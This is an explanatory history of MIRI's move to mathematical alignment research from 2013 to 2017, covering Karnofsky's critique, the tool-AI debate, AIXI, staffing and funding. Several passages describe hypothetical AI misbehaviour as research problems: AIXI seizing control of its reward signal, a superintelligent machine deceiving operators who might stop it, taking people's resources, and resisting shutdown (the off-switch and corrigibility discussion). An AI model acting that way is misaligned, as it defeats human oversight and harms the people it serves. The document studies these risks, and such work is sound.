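# MIRI's shift to a formal technical agenda, 2014–2017

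## What was MIRI before it turned to mathematics?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of AI systems more intelligent than people. Until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute, and outsiders knew it for its essays, yearly conference and online community of readers. That year its leaders gave up most of these activities and turned the institute into a small mathematics research group. It released its first research agenda in December 2014, on how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, and a second in 2016, on future systems developed from the machine learning of the time. Both agendas aimed at AI that is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably pursues goals beneficial to people.

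Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's history page, its original purpose was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Within about three years Yudkowsky had dropped this assumption, and most of the institute's research had shifted to making such an AI benevolent, or "Friendly", as he called it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early attempt by Yudkowsky, described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology might differ from a human's. Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed MIRI in 2016, believed that very few others were paying the problem much attention at the time.

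For most of the following decade, however, research was the smaller part of the institute's work. From 2006 to 2012 it held the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of technology. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. LessWrong, a community blog, grew out of these posts, and its readers took up his ideas and vocabulary. Staff also trained people in "rationality", by which they meant habits of clear thinking and good decisions.

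### Karnofsky's criticism

GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, was repeatedly asked to assess the institute. In June 2010 it wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits that deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010). Its co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2012), gave the full reasons on 11 May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong, a site read by the institute's supporters.

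Karnofsky had three objections to the institute's argument. In the first, he supposed that it builds a vastly intelligent AI with a goal it believes to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people have checked the formal argument for this. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. The proof might contain an error, the formal definition of safety might leave out something people care about, or the AI's model of the world might be wrong in a way that shows only after it has begun to act. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His main analogy, taken from a comment by Wei Dai, was to cryptography. Researchers there have worked on security proofs for decades and still find mistakes in the proofs or in their definitions of "secure". The objection rested on a more general worry about any complex plan that nobody can test in stages.

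Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent works out the best action and then carries it out. Karnofsky saw no reason a very intelligent program could not run as a tool. If it could, people might use it to study the safety of agents, and earlier theory about Friendliness would no longer be useful.

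His third objection was that nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. He therefore thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant by the time such AI arrived. This objection applies to a mathematical theory at least as much as to an essay, since even a correct theorem would not help if it described the wrong kind of machine.

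Karnofsky was equally critical of the organisation. It published little for its size, and its core staff seemed to him busier with LessWrong and rationality training than with Friendliness theory. It had few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of success. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He considered reducing extinction risks a promising cause, but he thought donors would better serve the institute's own mission by withholding their money for the time being.

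Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the institute as a research fellow in September 2011 and soon became its executive director, read the post in draft. He agreed that most of its complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing. In the comments, staff described improvements already under way. For example, the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. Muehlhauser recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. He attributed the lack of research to the need for a few million dollars a year and a supply of gifted, concerned mathematicians to support a serious research team, and said that only outreach could produce either.

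Yudkowsky addressed the second objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). A program facing a hard, general problem cannot examine every possible plan, he argued, so the plans it displays depend on how it searches as well as on how it scores them. If the program recommends a DNA sequence whose protein is supposed to cure cancer, no human can verify unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. A designer might require that users understand the recommendation, but the program would then choose explanations by their effect on the user's mind. If it scored explanations by how good the final result was, a falsehood that led the user to that result could score best. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool would need much the same specialists as an agent, people who could look at a mathematical specification and see what it would do in the world.

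The reply seriously weakens the idea that tools are safe by default. It does not settle whether tools are still the safer design, and it does little to answer the objection about untested plans, because more specialists do not supply the missing experiments. Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI risk, which he listed first in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He was influenced by, among other things, the reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

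### The decision of 2013

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation. It set aside most of the proceeds in a special fund for Friendly AI researchers, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The buyer also wanted to end the confusion caused by both organisations having "Singularity" in their names, and on 30 January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced its new name. Researchers had told the institute that they might feel awkward working under a name that sounded narrow or partisan, and the new name also suited its growing focus on technical work. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the rationality training.

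The change of strategy followed in April, after three months of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* announced less outreach and a move to mathematical research on Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). MIRI reasoned that more outreach might add little, and that two more prestigious university groups could do it, one at Oxford that had recently expanded its outreach and one at Cambridge that was just beginning.

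The case for mathematics rested on a comparison with other research. Forecasting and strategy needed rare skills, and the results depended on assumptions that many academics did not share. The philosophical side of Friendly AI, such as what human values would become on reflection, was so confused that nobody could yet state its problems clearly. A mathematician, by contrast, can work on a well-stated problem without caring whether it matters for the future of humanity. MIRI also believed it had an advantage here, because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI.

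The staff were particularly impressed by the results of their first research workshop, which had four participants. It took place in November 2012 and led to a new way of combining logic with probability. Within hours of the draft going online, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that the move to mathematics had been a goal for roughly ten years, and he mentioned Gowers again. The episode was good evidence that mathematicians would look at such work, but their interest could not show whether the work bore on the safety of real machines.

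MIRI (2014) made the wider case a year later in *Why MIRI?*, a short profile for a book on effective altruism, the movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good. The profile argued that people yet to be born vastly outnumber the living, and that no development will affect them more than smarter-than-human AI. Yet perhaps fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on making it Friendly. The profile put the arrival of such AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner, and warned that the mathematics might take several decades, so the work had to start early. MIRI's output, at least, changed quickly. By its own count in *2013 in Review*, the institute released about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all previous years combined, though the earlier total was small.

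### Four ideas behind the mathematics

In its 2013 strategy, MIRI hoped that its philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical ones, as questions about rationality and induction had. Its examples included John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The research that followed assumed both theories, along with some logic.

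**Expected utility.** An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions in the light of beliefs and goals. A *utility function* U gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. If P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o when the agent takes action a, the expected utility of a is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

and a rational agent takes the action for which this sum is largest. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and you rate staying dry with your hands free at 10, staying dry but carrying an umbrella at 8, and getting wet at 0. Taking the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather. Leaving it is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so you take it; with a 10% chance of rain, leaving it would be worth 9. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if by this rule,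 for some utility function. (One condition is that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.) The theorem puts no limit on what the agent wants, and for that reason a perfectly rational agent can still be a dangerous one.

**Probability as degree of belief.** The 30% above need not describe a frequency. It can measure how strongly someone expects rain, and Bayes' rule tells that person how to revise it. A drawer holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. You take one at random, toss it three times and get three heads. The two-headed coin produces this with certainty and the fair one with probability 1/8, so your probability of holding the two-headed coin rises from 1/2 to

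$$\frac{\tfrac12\times 1}{\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac18}=\frac{8}{9}.$$

The standard rules also require you to assign probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what you know, including the answer to a sum you have not had time to do. This is harmless for coins, but it is a serious gap for a machine whose work is largely unfinished calculation, and much of MIRI's later research was about filling it.

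**Formal theories and their limits.** A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check every step. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, starts from 0 and a symbol S for "the next number", so that 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms concern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). A proof is a finite list of statements, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines. The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 runs, in essence:

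$$SS0+SS0=S(SS0+S0)=SS(SS0+0)=SSSS0.$$

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to represent statements and proofs by numbers, which lets arithmetic express facts about its own proofs. One such fact is that no proof of 0 = 1 exists, which means that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By his second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this statement if it is consistent. The same holds for every consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Adding the missing statement as a new axiom gives a stronger theory, which proves that the old one is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, a close relative of this result, leads to the difficulty that Yudkowsky was writing up in the spring of 2013, which is that a machine that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own proof system is trustworthy.

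**Solomonoff induction and AIXI.** In 1964 Solomonoff proposed a way for an ideal reasoner to predict the next item in a sequence, given no other knowledge. His method treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that shorter programs count for more. The reasoner discards all programs whose output contradicts the data so far and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. Suppose the data are 01010101, and that a program of 20 bits prints 01 forever while one of 40 bits prints those eight digits and then only 1s. Between these two, the odds that the next digit is 0 are 2²⁰ to 1, about a million to one. The full method considers infinitely many programs, and no computer can carry it out, because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever produce the required output.

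Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, combined this predictor with the maximising of reward around the year 2000 and named the resulting agent AIXI. At each step k it takes an action a and receives an observation o and a numerical reward r, and it plans ahead to a final step m:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,T(q,a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}r_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

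The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting. It runs over every program q that, when run on a universal computer T, would output exactly these observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The rest of the formula is expected utility over many steps, with total reward as the utility. AIXI thus defines an extremely capable agent exactly, in one line, assuming unlimited computing power.

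In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky used AIXI to show what a safety specialist would notice in an equation. AIXI maximises its reward signal, so a capable enough agent's best plan is to seize control of whatever sends the signal. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter came to agree after discussions with the institute's staff. The formula also places the agent outside the world it reasons about. Each program q takes in actions and returns observations, but the agent's own computation is not part of q, so AIXI cannot represent the possibility that an action will destroy the machine it runs on. In Yudkowsky's example, it might drop an anvil on its own head. More computing power would not fix either problem, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount.

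## Who carried out the new research, and who paid for it?

At the end of 2013, the first year of the new strategy, MIRI had five full-time employees. Yudkowsky was the only researcher, and the other four ran the organisation. In MIRI's review of the year, Muehlhauser defended this ratio by arguing that administrators are easier to find than people who can do this kind of mathematics, so an institute should hire enough of them to spare its researchers grant proposals, event planning and even bibliographies. MIRI was free to avoid the common university practice of giving such work to the best people.

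It still had to find the researchers. The table below draws on MIRI's announcements and yearly reviews.

| Date | Full-time researchers | Joined since the previous date | Left research |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 1 | | |
| End of 2014 | 3 | Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares (April) | |
| End of 2015 | 6 | Patrick LaVictoire (March), Jessica Taylor (August), Andrew Critch (September), Scott Garrabrant (December) | Soares (June), to become executive director |
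| End of 2016 | 7 | Ryan Carey (September), on a junior, fixed-term post | |
| July 2017 | about 9 | Sam Eisenstat, Marcello Herreshoff (both April), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski | LaVictoire, Taylor |

The last figure, nine, is a calculation that assumes nobody else came or went. MIRI had seven researchers in March 2017, according to its *2016 in review* (2017), and its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced four arrivals and two departures. Taylor, one of the two who left, had led the second agenda. MIRI had wanted a core team of about ten since the summer of 2015, and in March 2017 it expected to reach that size within three or four months, so it seems to have come close.

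The researchers had different kinds of training. Soares was working at Google when he found MIRI's online list of recommended courses, and he taught himself enough mathematics from its textbooks to attend a workshop in December 2013. According to MIRI (2017), Eisenstat had done research in mathematical logic at the University of Waterloo and had then worked at Google on building deep-learning models automatically. Herreshoff had a mathematics degree from Stanford, had received two honourable mentions in the Putnam competition for university students, and had worked for five years as a software engineer at Google.

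### Workshops as a way to hire

After the success of a four-person meeting in November 2012, MIRI recruited mainly through research workshops. It held five in 2013. Each began with a day or two of tutorials on unsolved problems, which the participants then tried to make progress on. Twelve people attended the three-week April workshop, though only five could stay throughout. MIRI treated it partly as a trial, and presented as many problems as it could to learn which were tractable and who was good at them.

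Three lines of work advanced most at the April workshop. Paul Christiano, a MIRI research associate who later reviewed its papers for Open Philanthropy, was working on how a system that assigns probabilities to statements could also assign them to statements about its own probabilities. LaVictoire was studying programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code, and Fallenstein was trying to get around the problem that a machine relying on proof cannot trust its own proof system. The other four workshops each lasted a week, had between 8 and 13 participants, and covered narrower topics. Muehlhauser judged that participants made less progress per day in July than in April. The December workshop produced seven short technical reports.

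In all, 35 researchers took part that year. MIRI opened an application page in June and had received 227 serious applications by the end of December. It considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of them attended a workshop in 2013. About half of those 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. First-time participants gave a median answer of 8.5 when asked how happy they were to have come, on a scale from 0 to 10. This is a good sign for recruitment but tells us little about the research.

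Muehlhauser acknowledged that only 15 of the 35 had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics, and that three held a university post at the level of assistant professor or above. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. He wanted more experienced people, who would know the related results and how to write for peer review. The strongest researchers he approached often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or was too unclear to be worth the effort of understanding.

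Muehlhauser also qualified one of the arguments for the move to mathematics. In April 2013 MIRI had counted on mathematicians to work on a well-stated problem without caring about its purpose. After a year of workshops he still thought that much of the work could be done this way. But the workshops had led to less independent research than he had hoped, and he found that the people who contributed most thought about the problems as safety problems, while others could work all day on something that looked closely related but didn't help the theory.

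The first two hires, Fallenstein and Soares, came from the workshops. MIRI wrote in announcing their appointments that Fallenstein had attended four workshops and that Soares had shown at his first that he could contribute in several ways, including as a writer. The institute then held only one workshop in 2014 so that its staff had time to write up results and recruit. Recruitment still fell short of Muehlhauser's goals, mostly because he had too few staff to start new initiatives, according to MIRI's *2014 in review* (2015).

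The process worked best with Garrabrant. He visited Berkeley briefly in 2014 and, at the first workshop of 2015, proposed a conjecture about using the lengths of proofs to work out what would follow if an algorithm chose differently. He became a paid associate and joined the staff that December. In 2016 he led the work on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which MIRI considered possibly its most significant technical result. Eisenstat showed that Garrabrant's conjecture was false, then that a revised version was also false, and joined the staff in 2017.

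MIRI already knew all four people who joined in 2017. Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on and off in the 2000s and had attended the November 2012 workshop. Demski had taken part in the July 2013 workshop, and both he and Benson-Tilsen had been visitors in 2014 and paid associates in 2015. The workshops let MIRI watch people work for years before hiring them, but they were much less successful at bringing in established academics.

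### From Muehlhauser to Soares

On 6 May 2015 Muehlhauser announced that he would leave on 1 June for a research position at GiveWell, whose co-executive director, Karnofsky, had advised donors three years earlier not to give to MIRI. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) explained that he had a passion for research and had been reluctant to give it up when the board asked him to lead the institute in 2011. He also wrote that GiveWell suited him as well as MIRI did.

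Open Philanthropy was not yet a separate organisation. GiveWell ran it jointly with Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, and Open Philanthropy still listed completing the separation among its goals for 2016. This is why the staff profile *Luke Muehlhauser*, published by Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, dates his arrival there to 2015. Muehlhauser said he would keep donating to MIRI and serve as a close adviser. MIRI's future reviewers therefore had a colleague who supported the institute, though Open Philanthropy attributed the judgements in its 2016 assessment mainly to Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Karnofsky.

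Soares took over on 1 June with the board's unanimous support (Muehlhauser 2015, *June 2015 Newsletter*). He had been a researcher for little more than a year. According to Soares (2015, *Introductions*), he had written about a dozen papers in that time, half of them as the main author, and six belonged to the first agenda. He had led a robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres and helped found "a startup or two", but he had never held a professional leadership post.

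The direction of the research hardly changed, since Soares had helped to write the agenda. In a public question session that June, he said the biggest shift would probably be more contact with mainstream academics, and that Muehlhauser would probably have pushed the same way. Soares also said he would think more about international coordination and much less about specific mathematical problems. The research team was down to three, with Taylor due in August, so the research time lost to Soares's promotion mattered.

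When asked how MIRI measured its success, he gave measures that included forum posts, papers, conferences attended, workshop attendees, and results by people outside the institute. He also included progress on the core problems, but called it "a very fuzzy metric" and said this was why the concrete numbers mattered. Most of these numbers measure activity, and MIRI could improve them without getting closer to safe machines.

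### Beyond the staff

In 2014 MIRI began supporting local groups, called MIRIx, in which mathematicians and computer scientists met to study its research agenda. By March 2015, 14 groups were active around the world, and about 85 people had attended at least one session. MIRI was also starting to pay the most productive members to do part-time research from home. It sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015, according to *2015 in review* by Malo Bourgon (2016), then MIRI's second-in-command.

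The same year, MIRI launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public website where researchers posted results before, or instead of, writing papers. MIRI's staff and collaborators made 139 posts there in 2015, some of them substantial. Vanessa Kosoy, an associate, developed a theory of the best estimates a reasoner with limited computing time can make of quantities that would take too long to calculate. Much of it appeared first on the forum, and a draft was later one of the five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed. Another post, which MIRI credited at different times to Benson-Tilsen and to Eisenstat, helped establish which kinds of self-reflection are possible for a reasoner.

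The associates' programme also grew. Associates had mostly been unpaid collaborators, but after a successful fundraiser in the summer of 2015, MIRI could pay researchers based elsewhere for significant amounts of their time. Seven people made major contributions under the new arrangement that year, including Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Ramana Kumar, who worked with Fallenstein on self-reference in a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs.

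In the summer of 2015 MIRI also held six workshops and sponsored a three-week fellows programme, run with the Center for Applied Rationality, for people who wanted to learn alignment research skills. Bourgon said these events led to job offers to Garrabrant and to Mihály Bárász, who had attended the November 2012 workshop. Bárász accepted but planned to start later, and he was not among the four arrivals that MIRI announced in July 2017. MIRI ran the fellows programme again in 2016.

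The largest event of the period was the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held over several weeks in 2016. Soares's team had originally planned to pay interested professors their summer salaries to work in Berkeley, but changed the plan on the advice of two new research advisers, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell. The series instead brought together more than fifty researchers for shorter visits, with eighteen talks and three weekend workshops. The early workshops had lacked senior academics, but the speakers at this series included Russell, Selman, Tom Dietterich and Francesca Rossi.

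One area that benefited was research on corrigibility, which means that a machine does not resist correction. MIRI had made little progress on it in 2015 and wondered whether the problem was harder than it had thought. Bourgon became more optimistic partly because of discussions at the colloquium, including one about a proposal from Russell's group in which a machine and a person cooperate while the machine learns what the person wants. The discussions fell short of a research result, but they were the kind of contact that Soares had promised.

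The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity awarded MIRI $75,000 for a corrigibility project with Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, but they could not fill the post in time and the project was abandoned. Russell later received a large grant from Open Philanthropy to found his own centre for such problems. MIRI also postponed its search for a type theorist, a specialist in the formal languages behind theorem provers, and left the work to an intern. Soares had said in June 2015 that the institute needed talent more than money, though he expected this to reverse by the end of the year.

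### The donors

Most of the money came from private supporters. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, slightly less than in 2013, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave $526,316. The Thiel Foundation, the investor Peter Thiel's charity, gave about $250,000 in 2014, including $100,000 that matched other people's gifts. Thiel stopped giving in 2015.

New donors more than replaced him, and contributions in 2015 rose by 28% to $1,584,109. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) reports that the summer appeal raised about $632,000 from 263 donors, more than any of the institute's earlier fundraisers. An anonymous donor gave $219,000 in one payment. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the conference in Puerto Rico, awarded MIRI $250,000 over three years for work on the first agenda. MIRI also administered two smaller grants from the same funder, $49,310 for AI Impacts,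 a forecasting project run by Katja Grace, and $36,750 for Kumar's work on self-reference. Of the money from these three awards, $166,943 arrived in 2015.

That year the institute spent $1.65 million and took in about $1.6 million. Its budget had been $950,000 in 2014, so spending grew by nearly three quarters while the research team doubled from three to six. When Open Philanthropy looked at the accounts in 2016, MIRI held $2.4–2.6 million in reserve, more than a year's costs. Soares told the funder that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff. He wanted to spend anything beyond that on prizes for solving open problems in AI safety.

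In 2016 MIRI replaced its usual summer and winter appeals with a single one, from 16 September to 31 October. The basic target was $750,000, and 251 donors gave $589,248, about $160,000 short. (MIRI later corrected the total to $595,947.) Gifts in November and December made up the shortfall. MIRI received about $430,000 in December without an appeal, more than in either of the two previous Decembers, when it had run one. Bourgon suspected that regular supporters had waited until the end of the year, and he thought that public recommendations, including those from Beckstead and Dewey at Open Philanthropy, had encouraged some of them.

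MIRI received $2,285,200 in contributions in 2016, 44% more than in 2015. Much of the increase came from a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson, a private donor. The number of donors also rose, from 491 to 571, and MIRI kept 89% of its 2015 donors' support, measured in dollars.

Under MIRI's 2016 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked how MIRI expected to do at publishing its work and getting academics to cite it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it planned to publish more in leading venues, but that the advantage of a nonprofit was its freedom to do work that was neither profitable for industry nor rewarded in academic careers. This is a fair case for having such an institute, but it leaves donors without the usual signs of whether the work is good. The commenter replied that there was too little evidence of good research, such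 as academic endorsement or involvement from industry, to justify a turnover of $2 million a year, and that MIRI's assurance that experts would be persuaded if they took the time was not enough.

Donors did not seem discouraged. On 30 May 2017, an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum unexpectedly gave MIRI $1.01 million, its largest single donation at the time, which MIRI announced in *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017). In October, Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million, the first part of a new $3.75 million grant. The December appeal then raised $2,504,625, twice its highest target and more than all the contributions of 2016. MIRI counted 358 donors, though its *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) gave the number as 341.

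Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave nearly a third of the December total, donating $763,970 towards the end of the month. Two bitcoin investors, Christian Calderon and Marius van Voorden, were also among the largest donors, and three professional poker players, Dan Smith and Tom and Martin Crowley, matched gifts to MIRI up to $300,000. Even without Buterin's donation, the appeal would have raised almost three times as much as the one in 2016. MIRI wrote in *Fundraising success* (2018) that it planned to use part of the new income to offer top candidates higher salaries where necessary.

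## Why solve the problem in principle before solving it in practice?

Most of this money paid for mathematics about machines that nobody yet knew how to build. MIRI explained why it started there in its first agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). It released the agenda on 23 December 2014 and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein later revised the agenda as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). In July 2015 MIRI published a fuller defence by Soares, *MIRI's Approach*.

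The argument begins with the limits of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the best, to design an oscillator on a circuit board. One circuit used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver, rather than using capacitors as a human engineer would have. It picked up an oscillating signal from a nearby computer and amplified it. The circuit passed its test, but it would have failed in a room without a computer. A simulation would not have revealed the fault, because it would have included only the features that seemed relevant, and radio reception was not one of them.

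Soares and Fallenstein expected a machine more intelligent than people to find much stranger solutions. Such a machine could also do far more damage. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so by default the machine would have reason to take resources that people are using and to deceive operators who might stop it. Soares called extensive testing essential but not sufficient. The circuit supports him only in part. A search can exploit a feature its designers never considered, but Bird and Layzell found this one by building the circuit, and a second test in another room would have exposed it. The case for theory depends on the further claim that the first such failure of a superintelligent machine could be catastrophic.

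If tests are not enough, the designers need to know why the system works. Soares and Fallenstein divided this knowledge into two parts: precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and precisely why this system should solve it. The second part has to wait for a practical design for smarter-than-human AI. Researchers can study the first part before then, and it became the subject of the agenda.

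### Poe, Shannon and chess

MIRI's main example was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay arguing, correctly, that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was a hoax with a person hidden inside. But part of his argument was that no machine could play chess. He compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, he argued, so gears can carry it out. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the position on the board, and even if your own move did, your opponent's would not.

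In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly. Each legal move leads to a new position and each reply to another, and together they form a tree whose branches all end in a win, a draw or a loss. Score these endings 1, 0 and −1 from White's point of view. The program then works backwards from the endings and gives every position s a value:

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the score of } s & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_{s'}V(s') & \text{if White is to move}\\ \min_{s'}V(s') & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

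Here s′ stands for each position reachable in one legal move. White chooses the move with the highest value, and Black chooses the move with the lowest.

A smaller game shows how this works. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces one or two counters wins at once. A player who faces three loses, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. A player who faces four therefore wins by taking one. The method answers Poe's objection because it covers every move the opponent could make, so the player doesn't have to guess.

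The full game tree for chess is far too large to search, but once programmers had a description of perfect play, they could approximate it. A program can look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is, for example by counting the pieces. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, did not search the full tree. Soares and Fallenstein argued that it would be hard to justify confidence in such shortcuts without first understanding game trees and how to work back through them. They wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence.

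The chess example shows that someone can solve a problem on paper decades before machines solve it in practice, and that the solution can supply concepts for later programs. But general intelligence may not be the same kind of problem. Chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning, so Shannon started with a clear problem. For a machine acting in the world, stating the problem is much of the difficulty. The analogy also assumes that practical AI systems will approximate some ideal method, as chess programs do, and that studying the ideal will therefore help people understand the systems.

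### A computer the size of Jupiter

In the 2015 post, Soares used the lesson from chess to find research problems by asking what people would still be unable to build if the task were far simpler. His example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and some robotic factories, for the sole purpose of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond was defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and it did not matter what the machine took apart to get the carbon. According to Soares, nobody knew how to write this program, so more computing power would not have been enough.

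Such a computer would make some other tasks possible, for example answering questions about pictures displayed by an indestructible box that scores the answers. A limited version of AIXI, which would consider every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, would become very good at this. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan might be to open it and alter the score.

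This method fails for diamond because the world does not produce a score. The machine has to model the world, predict what each plan would lead to, and identify which predicted future contains the most diamond. But the hypotheses in an AIXI-like program are opaque. The program can calculate what observations each one predicts, but it has no way to find the carbon atoms inside. Even if a programmer somehow labelled the atoms, the machine would have to recognise diamond in a new description once it discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. A supervisor could instead press a reward button whenever the machine did something useful for making diamond. This would be much easier to program, but Soares doubted that a signal controlled by a supervisor much less intelligent than the machine could always produce the right behaviour.

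Soares thought most AI researchers were trying to solve in practice what people could already solve in principle. MIRI chose to work on problems that nobody yet knew how to solve even with unlimited computing power. Soares did not expect anyone to run the resulting algorithms. He pointed out that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI, yet its founders had named Shane Legg's thesis, a theoretical account of how to solve the kind of reward problems AIXI addresses, as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI. He also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, whose theory of computation proved useful once computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes.

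All of these examples are successes, and MIRI did not compare them with theories that people developed in advance and never used. Soares conceded that researchers could probably have gone quite far with neural networks without any formal understanding of probability, but he expected that they would have found it harder to design highly reliable systems.

### Four tests for choosing problems

This way of looking for problems produced far more of them than MIRI's three researchers could work on in July 2015. The agenda had used four tests to choose six topics. Under three of the tests, a problem had to be *tractable*, or concrete enough for immediate progress, as well as *uncrowded* and *focused*. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification, the mathematical checking of software, crucial but left it out because many researchers were already working on it. A focused problem was specifically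 about designing aligned systems, since a solution that merely made AI more capable could bring powerful systems closer before anyone knew how to use them safely.

Finally, the problem had to be one that people could not safely delegate to machines. If a machine had reasons to deceive its operators, they could not safely ask it to work out how to remove those reasons. Computer vision does not meet this condition, because a capable automated engineer could improve it even if the engineer's own sight were poor at first, and most intelligent machines would have reason to improve their sight.

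The focus test was the hardest to meet. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that some people found the agenda's work on decision theory and logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that would take too much calculation to settle) closer to general AI theory than to safety research. They agreed that solutions might help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but they expected the solutions to make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, which they changed to "markedly easier" in the revision. They again supported this with the argument from chess. Soares's 2015 list of tests omits this one and keeps the other three.

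### What Yudkowsky counted as progress

In an email before Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI safety was mainly progress in conceptual clarity. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes an excerpt. His example was an AI's off switch. People begin by joking that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. They make progress when they recognise the open problem of how to design an agent that gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown. MIRI called one approach to this *utility indifference*. The next step is to solve the problem for a machine with unlimited computing power, and a much later step is to find a version that works with the machine learning of the day. Yudkowsky said that Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for utility indifference "completely failed to work",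 but he still considered it a lot of progress because anyone who had studied it would know that there was a problem to solve.

Yudkowsky did not see difficult proofs as a good sign. Where MIRI's current solution looked hard, he thought its researchers were still confused about the subject. He thought the techniques that eventually made an AI safe would probably have "very simple cores". Each idea would take three paragraphs to explain, and reviewers would think they could have come up with it themselves. He compared these techniques to Judea Pearl's causal models, which rest on a simple idea, although it is hard to prove all the clever things Pearl said about them.

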